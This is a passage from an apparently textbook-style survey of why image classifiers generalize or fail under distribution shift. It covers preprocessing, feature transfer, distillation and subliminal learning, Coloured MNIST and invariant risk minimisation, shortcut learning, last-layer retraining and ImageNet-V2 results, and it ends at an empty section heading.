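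Networks trained on a single collection still read many digits in other styles, so varied training data can't fully explain why learning carries over. They can do this partly because software often removes some of the style before the network receives the image. Mehlig's exercise with iPad drawings isolates this effect by changing only the drawings, not the network.

Preprocessing can also account for part of what looks like generalization by the network. *Barnamala* (2026) tests transfer between two collections of handwritten digits in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The collections came from different writers, paper and scanners. A network trained on one correctly classified 76.6% of the digits in the other, but only after the researchers had inverted the target images so that both collections had white digits on black. Hosseini and colleagues' network did badly on inverted digits,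 so this step may account for much of the success.

The network's design removes some other differences, such as small shifts. Convolution and averaging do this even with random weights, so training can't be the cause.

### Features that several styles share

Digits in different styles share edges, corners and stroke ends, so detectors learned from one style may work for another. Venkatesan, Gattupalli and Li (2016) tested this in *Neural Dataset Generality*. They trained a convolutional network on one set of characters, fixed the weights of its feature layers, and trained only a new output layer on a second set. The new layer therefore had to classify the second set using features learned from the first.

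In one experiment, a network learned its features from only the digits 4, 5 and 8. A new output layer then had to learn the other seven digits from a few examples of each. For comparison, all layers of a new network were trained on the same examples.

| Examples per digit | Features from 4, 5 and 8, frozen | New network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 91.0% | 83.3% |
| 50 | 96.4% | 90.8% |

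Venkatesan and colleagues chose the digits 4, 5 and 8 by trial and error to exaggerate the effect, so others would probably help less. They also didn't try frozen layers with random weights. Part of the advantage could therefore come from having far fewer weights to fit to so few examples.

In a comparison of whole datasets, features learned from every other character collection worked well on MNIST, which the researchers called one of the most specific datasets. Features learned from English characters or house numbers even worked better on Kannada characters than features learned from Kannada itself. The researchers suggest this is because Kannada characters consist mainly of curves, so a network trained on them learns few other shapes. If so, training on more varied shapes can work better than training on the target script.

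The Devanagari experiment shows that a network's features can transfer better than its predictions. Keeping the features and fitting a new output layer to labelled digits from the target collection raised accuracy from 76.6% to 85.4%. Some of the original errors therefore came from how the old output layer combined the features.

### A preference for simple rules

Many different rules fit the same training digits, and most of them would fail on new ones. Limited size doesn't stop a network from learning those rules, since Nakkiran's network could fit even mislabelled examples. Networks often do well on new digits anyway, so something in training must lead them to rules that carry over. A common proposal is that training tends to produce simple rules.

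The effect is easiest to follow in a classifier with a single layer whose weights w start at zero. Each training step adds some multiple of a training image to the weights, so w is always a weighted sum of training images. Now add to an image x a pattern u that doesn't overlap with any training image, such as a mark in a corner that was always black. The score becomes

w · (x + u) = w · x + w · u = w · x

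because w · u is zero. The mark has no effect. A rule that did respond to it would have fitted the training data equally well, but training never produces such a rule. With random starting weights, the mark does add noise, so many training methods also shrink all the weights slightly at every step, which gradually removes it.

Deeper networks behave somewhat as this calculation predicts. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the weights in each layer responded mainly to a small number of directions, and the features of the training images lay mostly in those directions. A change of style that falls outside those directions should therefore have little effect.

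The evidence that a preference for simplicity causes this carryover is weaker than the evidence for the other causes. Researchers can change the preprocessing or freeze a layer and measure the result, but they cannot easily remove a preference for simplicity and leave everything else the same. That preference can also favor the wrong rule, such as "mostly blue means airplane," which is simpler than any description of an airplane.

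### A student network trained without 3s

A network can also learn about images missing from its training set by imitating another network that did train on them. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used a procedure called distillation, training a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher" network.

The useful information is in the teacher's low probabilities. For one image of a 2, the teacher might give a probability of 10⁻⁶ to "3" and 10⁻⁹ to "7". This means the image looks more like a 3 than a 7, but such tiny numbers hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues enlarged them by raising the temperature, a constant that divides all the scores before the softmax function. If these were the only three classes, a temperature of 20 would change the probabilities to about 54% for "2", 27% for "3" and 19% for "7".

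Hinton and colleagues trained a large network, the teacher, on all 60,000 MNIST training digits, randomly shifted by up to two pixels. It misread 67 of the 10,000 test digits. A smaller network trained only on the labels misread 146, but the same kind of network misread only 74 when it also had to match the teacher's outputs. The smaller network had no convolutional layers, and its training images were never shifted. Hinton and colleagues concluded that the teacher's outputs had passed on what the teacher had learned from shifted digits. The teacher had other advantages, so the shifted digits may explain only part of the improvement.

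They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. It still labelled 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly, or 87%. The network adds a constant, called a bias, to each class's score, and most of the errors occurred because the bias for "3" was much too low after training without any 3s. Raising it by 3.5 brought the number correct to 996, or 98.6%. This is like the correction for label shift, since adding 3.5 to a score multiplies that class's probability by about 33 before rescaling. They chose the value that worked best on the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it should.

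"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports an experiment in which a student network learned to match a larger network's output probabilities on images of only 7s and 8s. The student misread 47.3% of all test digits. Lowering its biases for 7 and 8 reduced the error to 13.2%, even though its training images included none of the other eight digits.

The student got information about the missing digits from the teacher, which had trained on them. Whenever the teacher assigned a higher probability of "3" to one 8 than to another, the student could learn which features are evidence for a 3. With ordinary labels, it would have learned only that "3" is never the answer.

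Knowledge about styles can pass between networks in the same way. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), a teacher network trained on three versions of MNIST, and student networks learned to imitate it using only the original digits. The students still came to treat coloured digits much as the teacher did.

### Learning to read digits from noise

Cloud, Le and colleagues went further in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), where the student's training images contain no digits at all. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times:

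1. Create a network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three auxiliary outputs that stand for nothing. Give the teacher and the student identical copies of its random starting weights.
2. Train the teacher to classify MNIST digits, using only the ten digit outputs.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise.
4. Test the student on MNIST, using its ten digit outputs.

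The students read 55.3% of the test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual students ranged from 26% to 76%.

This is possible because all 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Training the teacher on digits changes those layers, which also changes its auxiliary outputs. To match those outputs, the student has to change its own hidden layers, and its changes tend to resemble the teacher's because both models started from the same weights.

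A short calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step, Δ = −ηg, where g is the gradient of its error on the digits, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the step size. On a noise image, its auxiliary outputs change by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains the effect of each weight on each auxiliary output. The student's first step towards matching them, with step size η′, is η′JᵀJΔ. This changes the student's own error on the digits by about

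g · η′JᵀJΔ = −(η′/η) ‖JΔ‖²

The result can't be positive. If the teacher's step changed the auxiliary outputs at all, matching them reduces the student's error on digits it has never trained on. The calculation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Otherwise, g and J would come from different networks, and most of the gap between the two networks' auxiliary outputs would be unrelated to digits.

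Real training takes many steps, so the calculation doesn't guarantee the result. Kitkana and Arora found that 78% of the student's steps pointed in a direction that reduced its error on digits. The effect of each step was tiny because its direction was nearly at right angles to the one that reduces the error fastest, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed the part of every step that reduced the error, accuracy fell to 10.1%, as expected. The student still matched the auxiliary outputs just as well, so learning to read digits was a by-product that it didn't need for its task.

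Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, used a network with one hidden layer and tested which conditions matter:

| Condition | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| Same start, only the hidden layer trained | 73.1% |
| Same start, only the auxiliary output layer trained | 8.4% |

Accuracy also rose steeply as the number of auxiliary outputs increased from one to about ten. A forum post, *zroe1's shortform*, offers the intuition that a student learns roughly one direction of change for each auxiliary output. Noise images worked better than real MNIST digits. Li and colleagues suggest this is because noise varies in every direction and so activates more of the hidden layer.

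Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, dispute the need for shared starting weights. In their MNIST experiments, the starting weights didn't have to match closely, and success depended on whether the two networks had compatible output layers. This finding seems to contradict the 9.5% in the table, but both results would make sense if the output layers have to match, because a student with entirely different starting weights also has a different output layer.

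The effect also occurs in language models, where a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that favours some animal can come to favour that animal too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this as the student learning to add a fixed pattern to its internal activity. The paper finds that this explanation doesn't extend to MNIST, where students that could change only their biases (the fixed amounts a network adds) stayed close to 10% accuracy.

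Shared starting weights aren't strictly necessary in language models either, though they made the transfer much stronger in the smaller models in one study. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers with favourite animals, and counted how many came to favour the animal more than any comparison student did. In the smaller models, 97% did so when teacher and student came from the same model, compared with 19% when the models had started from different weights and had processed their original training data in a different order. Among these successful students, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points when the model was the same and by less than one point when it was different.

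### When inputs become very unfamiliar

As images become less like the training data, less of what a network has learned applies to them. Kang and colleagues found that the network's answers often drift towards one particular output rather than becoming arbitrary. This output, the *optimal constant solution*, is the one that would give the lowest average error on the training data if the network had to ignore the image. For an ordinary classifier, it consists of the class frequencies in the training data, so a network trained on MNIST drifts towards a probability of about 10% for every digit.

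Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data, much as Ben-David and colleagues propose for estimating a divergence. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the network's outputs were to the optimal constant. They measured this distance for each image and then averaged the distances, so confident answers in opposite directions could not cancel out.

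The cause seems to be that the weights respond to only a narrow set of directions. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds its biases. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside those directions, so the products shrink from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. In networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, setting the features in a late layer to zero gave an output close to the optimal constant.

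Designers can use this drift to make a network abstain on unfamiliar images. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, while abstaining earns 0. A network whose predictions drift towards these averages will therefore abstain, even though it never trained on unfamiliar images.

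The drift doesn't always occur, and Kang and colleagues say they can't yet fully predict when it will. It doesn't occur with adversarial images. High contrast can also counteract the drift by widening the gaps between the scores. The researchers exclude this case from their mathematical analysis by limiting the size of the input.

Even where the drift occurs, it can be too slow to prevent confident errors, as Kompa and colleagues' results on rotated digits suggest.

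## When does a cue that worked in training lead the classifier wrong?

A classifier can fail on an image that contains only familiar things if it relies on a cue that matched the label in training but no longer does. Researchers call such a cue a *shortcut*. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with cows and camels. If most training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, a network can score well by labelling green scenes "cow", but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach.

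Real photographs contain many cues, so it is hard to tell which one a network used. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore built a digit task with only two cues, shape and colour.

### Coloured MNIST

The task is to decide whether a digit is below five. Arjovsky and colleagues prepared each MNIST image in three steps:

1. Label the digits 0 to 4 "low" and the digits 5 to 9 "high".
2. Switch the label with a probability of 25%.
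3. Colour the digit green if its label is now "low" and red if it is "high", but use the wrong colour for a fixed share of images.

That share is 10% in one training set, 20% in a second and 90% in the test set. They call each set an *environment*, meaning a collection of examples from one set of conditions. A rule that uses a single cue has these accuracies:

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
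|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 10% |

A classifier that uses only a digit's shape can't exceed 75% accuracy on training or test data, because step 2 changed a quarter of the labels at random and the shape doesn't show which ones.

Combining the two cues doesn't make a network more accurate on the training data here. Over both training environments, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21% of the images, while shape is right and colour wrong in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11%, so colour is more likely to be right when the two conflict. The most accurate rule for the training data therefore follows colour every time, and it scores 10% in the test.

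Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) report in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a network with ordinary training scored 10.0%, the score it would get by following colour on every image. Arjovsky and colleagues' network scored 17.1%, so it didn't always follow colour, but it still did far worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Both networks found something close to the best rule for their training data, so neither result is a failure of training in the usual sense.

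### Looking for what stays the same

Colour's accuracy differs between the two training environments, which is a sign that colour is unreliable. Ordinary training mixes the environments and loses this information. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that mixing the two groups of writers in MNIST discarded the same kind of information.

Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), keeps data from the environments separate and looks for features that support the same best classifier in all of them. A red digit is "high" about 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, so the best prediction from colour differs between them. A digit shaped like a 7 is "high" 75% of the time in both, so the best prediction from shape is the same.

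Let Φ be the part of the network that turns an image into features, w the classifier that turns features into an answer, and R_e the average error in environment e. IRM chooses Φ and w to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), provided that w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every training environment

This is hard to compute, because checking the condition means finding the best classifier for each environment again whenever Φ changes. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues let Φ output the final score, multiply it by a single number w that they fix at 1, and minimise

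Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

If a slightly larger or smaller w would reduce the error in some environment, the scores there are underconfident or overconfident, and the second term penalises this.

A rule that follows colour with 85% confidence is not confident enough in the first environment and too confident in the second. Under the usual logarithmic measure of error, its squared slopes add up to a penalty of about 0.015. A rule that follows shape with 75% confidence has a slope of zero in both environments, so it has no penalty, but its error summed over the two is 0.28 higher than the colour rule's. The shape rule therefore has the lower total of error plus λ times the penalty only if λ is above about 19. Whoever trains the network has to choose λ, and a low value gives a network that follows colour.

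Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. An ordinary network that received the digits in grey, and so couldn't use colour, scored 73.0% in the test.

### How to choose a model without the test data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a program for comparing such methods under equal conditions. The first version covered nine methods and seven image collections. For each method and test environment, they trained networks with 20 random settings and then picked one. They repeated everything three times, which took 45,900 networks. They also compared three ways of making the pick, and on the reversed colours of Coloured MNIST the choice made all the difference to IRM:

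| Data used to pick the network | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Labelled images from the test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% |

The scores possible on held-out training images explain the first row. A network that ignores colour can score at most 75% on them, while one that follows colour can score 85%. Picking the network with the highest score therefore rejects those in which IRM has worked. The second method trains on one environment and checks on the other. Colour predicts the label in both, so the check does not penalise a network for using it. The method also leaves IRM with only one training environment, when IRM works by comparing several.

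Only the third method finds the good networks, and it needs labelled examples from conditions that are supposed to be unknown. Anyone with enough of those examples could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited this method to one check per setting and didn't count it as a valid benchmark. They argue that a training method with no rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. The original paper's 66.9% is close to the 65.2% here, so it is a reasonable estimate of IRM's accuracy with the right settings. However, a user without test data has no obvious way to find those settings.

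When networks were chosen using held-out training images, IRM averaged 66.0% across the seven collections and ordinary training averaged 67.0%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, however the networks were chosen.

In the same experiment, ordinary training did well without any special method when the training data included images in which the shortcut failed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tested on each of the other two environments, which put the reversed colours into the training data. Colour then agreed with the label in only 45% or 50% of the training images, and ordinary training scored 72.7% and 73.2%, close to the ceiling of 75%.

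Later work found problems with the penalty. It tests only whether multiplying all the scores by one number would help, so a network that is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others can still have a slope of zero. Arjovsky and colleagues had acknowledged that non-invariant rules can escape the penalty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version failed on variants of Coloured MNIST, most clearly where colour is the stable cue and shape the unstable one. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), which used another coloured MNIST with two colours per label, IRM did no better than ordinary training, although a network trained on grey images solved the task perfectly.

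Whether IRM could help also depends on how the shortcut arises. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) builds three more versions of Coloured MNIST to compare the cases. In one, the probability of each label given the coloured image is the same in every environment. Ordinary training already targets the right rule there, so an invariance penalty has little to correct.

### A pattern for each half of the digits

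*Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) added a subtler cue to MNIST than colour, which is easy to see and remove. It used the two image filters that Jo and Bengio had used to test for surface statistics. With the unfiltered originals, this made three kinds of image. In the harder version of the task, the training digits 0 to 4 were one kind, the training digits 5 to 9 were another, and all the test digits were the third.

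Unlike in Coloured MNIST, the pattern here only narrows the answer to five digits, so the network still has to learn shapes. The test pattern is also new rather than reversed, so it doesn't consistently point to the wrong five digits.

Wang and colleagues' remedy relies on knowing in advance which cue to discard. They added a small module that records how often pairs of brightness values occur next to each other, which captures texture but little shape. In a mixture of four digit collections, a simple classifier using the module's features identified an image's collection 74% of the time but its digit only 16% of the time. They removed from the network's scores everything a linear formula could predict from the module's scores, and trained on the remainder.

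When each half of the digits had its own pattern, this method was among the best, with a clear advantage in the hardest case, where the test digits were randomly filtered. But overall, a version with the texture module but not the removal step did about as well, so the removal step may not be what helped in the easier cases. When the patterns were unrelated to the digits, a version with an ordinary layer in place of the texture module did best. The method also slightly lowers accuracy on plain MNIST, because the texture module picks up some information about the digits and the removal step discards it.

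### Why the easier cue wins

In Coloured MNIST, colour was the more accurate cue in training, so any method that maximises training accuracy can be expected to use it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) found that networks also rely on an easy cue when a harder one predicts the label at least as well.

One measure of a cue's simplicity is the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. If one class has low values and the other has high values, a single cut-off separates them. A cue is more complex when the classes alternate along the scale, because separating them takes several cut-offs.

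Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that each had an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always had a 0 above a car, and the other a 1 above a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, and a network that received only the vehicles distinguished them 95.4% of the time. Yet all four types of network trained on the combined images used the digit alone. When the digits were swapped at random between images, the networks did no better than guessing. Swapping the vehicles barely changed the networks' accuracy or scores. A 0 above a truck therefore gets nearly the same confidence as a 0 above a car, so a confidence threshold would not detect the conflict between the cues.

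A version with ten classes gave the same result. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) paired each digit with one kind of photograph in training. When the test paired digits and photographs at random, the network's answers matched the digit about 99% of the time.

Shah and colleagues also built artificial data in which a simple cue could give at most 95% accuracy, while dozens of complex cues could each give 100%. The networks used only the simple cue and scored about 95%. Networks trained on the same amount of data without that cue reached 100%. So a preference for simple cues can lower accuracy even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

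The first steps of training suggest why this happens. Suppose a complex cue is 0 for one class, and either −1 or 1, equally often, for the other. A larger weight on this cue helps with the examples at 1 and hurts about as much with those at −1, so the effects nearly cancel. With a simple cue, every example moves the weight in the same direction. Once the simple cue accounts for the labels, little error is left to make the network learn anything else. Shah and colleagues proved that, for a network with one hidden layer and data of this kind, the weights on the simple cue grow while those on the complex one barely change.

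This same preference for simple rules may help networks to read new styles of digit. Whether it helps or harms depends on whether the simplest cue in the training data still works on the new inputs. It is less certain how extreme the preference is in natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the demonstrations used partly artificial data, where it is easier to define what counts as a feature. Shah and colleagues offer their wider conclusion as a conjecture. They also found that two common remedies, adversarial training and averaging several networks, did not remove the reliance on simple cues.

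### Equal scores, different failures

If the most accurate rule for the training data uses a shortcut, we expect every network trained on that data to fail in much the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different situation, in which many rules are equally accurate on held-out data and arbitrary details of training determine which one a network learns. They call this *underspecification*.

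D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance events in training. The researchers then tested every copy on ordinary photographs and on strongly altered ones.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
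| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would differ by about half a point on ordinary photographs and about 11 points on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't help identify the copies that did better on altered ones, because the correlation between the two was too weak to distinguish from zero.

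The seed still matters much less than the alteration. Pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, and no seed came close to making up for that. Underspecification explains why the copies differ, but not most of the damage they share. More training data reduced the damage but didn't remove the differences. A larger network that had first trained on 300 million other images scored 46.2% on the photographs with changed contrast, and its copies varied by 1.9 points, more than twice as much as those of ResNet-50.

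The distinction affects how much accuracy a remedy sacrifices on ordinary data. In Coloured MNIST, giving up the shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 85% to 75%. Where the problem is underspecification, some of the equally accurate rules may already be robust, and choosing one of them doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary data. But choosing one requires a test that can tell the rules apart, which a held-out set from the training distribution can't do.

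### Retraining only the last layer

A network that follows a shortcut may still have learned the right features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) examined this with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell land birds from water birds, and in 95% of the training images the background matches the bird.

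*Worst-group accuracy* is a network's accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background it handles worst. A network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds scored 38.4%. When the backgrounds in the test images were replaced with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on birds against grey. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

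To fix this, they keep the features and fit a new last layer, as in the Devanagari digit experiment, but they fit it on a small set of examples in which every combination is equally common. The table gives the results on four standard tests, two of which use text.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird (Waterbirds) | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
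| Blond hair or not (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| How two sentences relate (MultiNLI) | Words such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not (CivilComments) | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages fall because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works.

All these networks had first trained on large general collections, so they may have had features for birds or hair before they encountered the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested networks without this earlier training, using images much like Shah and colleagues', with a 0 or 1 above a second picture. When the top digit always matched the class in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. But when the second picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, a new last layer could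 identify it well from the networks' features. A new last layer could also identify digit shapes well in a coloured version of MNIST, even for networks that had initially scored 0%. Shah and colleagues had shown that the easy cue determined the answer, but in these experiments the features often still contained the harder cue, even though it did not affect the output.

### The limits of retraining

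The exception in that experiment was the pairing of digits with cars and trucks. When the digit matched the class in every training image, the features didn't contain enough information about the vehicle for a new last layer to use. The features did contain enough when the digit and class didn't match in 1% of the training images. A few such images in the original training data can therefore determine whether a new last layer can help.

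Retraining the last layer was also much less effective at reducing reliance on texture. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and fitted a new last layer to versions of the photographs in the style of paintings. On Geirhos and colleagues' images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the share of answers that matched the shape rose from 21% to 34%, far below the 81% from training the whole network on the painted versions.

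The remedy also assumes that someone knows the shortcut and can collect balanced data. In some later studies, retraining improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training set, which seemed to remove this requirement. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their measurements didn't support their first hypothesis, that training squeezes the features of each class together for training images but not for held-out ones.

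They then varied the balance directly, from 5 minority examples per 100 majority examples up to equal numbers, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining clearly improved on ordinary training only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it did harm when its data were less balanced. The earlier successes had used better-balanced data without making this explicit. For example, one method gives more weight to examples that the first network got wrong, which come mostly from the minority groups.

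*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening a network's features before fitting a simple classifier to them also helps. Whitening rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. Weighting a network's mistakes more heavily works only if the data contain examples that expose the shortcut. If every cow in the data stands on grass, a network that labels green scenes "cow" makes no mistakes on cows, so there are none to weight more heavily.

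## Do photographs and today's large models show the same pattern?

Most of the digit experiments used tiny images and small networks. To test whether larger networks behave the same way on photographs, researchers have mainly used ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes such as "payphone" and "rocking chair". By 2019, they had been tuning models on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to collect a new test set.

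### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs, from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the original images. They used only photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 candidates and asked them to pick the ones that contained a given object, such as a payphone. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. For each class, the researchers chose ten images whose selection frequencies were close to those of the original test images.

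Every model did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking barely changed:

| Model | Original test set | ImageNet-V2 | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 → 65 |

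With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one point of accuracy either way. The newest models lost slightly less than most older ones, because each extra point on the original images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. If the drop came from overfitting to the test set, with years of tuning on the same images favouring models that happened to suit them, the newest models should have lost the most.

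A further experiment makes overfitting unlikely to be the main cause of the ImageNet gap, though Rohlfs still reads the gap as a sign of substantial overfitting. Recht and colleagues built another test set from the same pool of candidates, using the ten images per class that workers had picked most often, and average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images. Easier images could hide some overfitting, but choosing different, correctly labelled images from one pool moved the average by 14 points, more than the whole gap.

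The new images seem harder for the models, though apparently not for people, who do about equally well on both sets. The size of the drop is also in doubt. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, cite an estimate that it shrinks to 3.6 points after correction for statistical biases in how ImageNet-V2 was built.

### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST allowed a cleaner version of this experiment. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out the original image processing closely enough to trace each MNIST digit to its source in the NIST collection and recreate the other 50,000. The released and recreated digits both come from the original 60,000, so there is much less reason to suspect that the new ones are harder.

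A version of LeNet-5 misread 0.82% of the official test digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones, about a third more. Models again ranked in nearly the same order on both sets. Overuse of the official digits may not explain the whole difference, because almost half of them were very clean digits written by only 48 census workers.

Yadav and Bottou also explain why rankings are more reliable than scores. Suppose one network misreads 200 of the 10,000 digits and another misreads 170. The uncertainty in each error rate is about as large as the difference between them. But both networks read the same digits, so the errors they share cancel out. If they share 160 errors, the first network alone misreads 40 digits and the second alone misreads 10, a split that is very unlikely to be chance. Yadav and Bottou conclude that a shifting data distribution is a far greater danger than an overused test set.

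### Accuracy on the line

The stable rankings are part of a more exact pattern. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models. For each pair of test sets, one in-distribution and one shifted, they plotted every model's two accuracies against each other. On many pairs, the points fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(A_shifted) ≈ u · Φ⁻¹(A_in) + v

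Here A_in and A_shifted are a model's accuracies on the two sets, and u and v are constants for that pair of sets. Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. Its inverse, the probit, turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain.

The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNet-V2, and 98.4% on satellite images taken in later years than the training images. Nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as neural networks. Longer training, or more training images from the same source, moved a model along the line but not above it. Ben-David and colleagues' theorem doesn't predict any of this, because it only limits how bad the second score can be.

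Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model that produces such a line, though they don't offer it as the true explanation. Give each image a difficulty τ, and let the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill s gets an image right with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaging over the test set gives

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

The probit of the accuracy is therefore (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which increases linearly with s. The same is true for a second test set with a different μ and σ, so plotting the two probits against each other gives a straight line. This works only if one number describes a classifier's skill and the same images are hard for all classifiers, so a classifier that is especially good at sketches would not fit.

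### Measuring robustness beyond the line

If better models do better on both sets, a high score on the shifted set doesn't show that a model copes unusually well with the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtract the accuracy that one would expect from the model's ordinary score:

ρ = A_shifted − β(A_in)

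They call ρ the *effective robustness*. The baseline β comes from a line fitted to many ordinary models, but two models from the table are enough for a rough example. AlexNet's accuracies of 56.5% and 44.0% have probits of 0.164 and −0.151, and ResNet-152's have probits of 0.782 and 0.440. The line through these two points has slope u = 0.955 and intercept v = −0.307. As a check, the line predicts an accuracy of 72.6% for PNASNet on ImageNet-V2, and the actual accuracy is 72.2%.

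CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captions, classified 76.2% of the original ImageNet test images correctly, which has a probit of 0.713. The line gives an expected probit of 0.955 × 0.713 − 0.307 = 0.374 on ImageNet-V2, which corresponds to an accuracy of 64.6%. CLIP scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness is about 5.5 points.

This was unusual, because Taori and colleagues had tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a method meant to make them robust, and most of these methods gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, where the test images are new photographs rather than altered old ones. The main exceptions were models trained on larger and more varied collections, and even they gained only one or two points. A larger collection wasn't enough by itself, since one network trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line.

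Effective robustness can also be misleading on its own. On a test that uses the worst of several similar video frames, adversarially trained networks were 6.7 points above the line on average. But those based on ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate on the frames than a normally trained ResNet-50, and they were above the line only because their accuracy on the ordinary test had fallen even further.

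### Where the line breaks down

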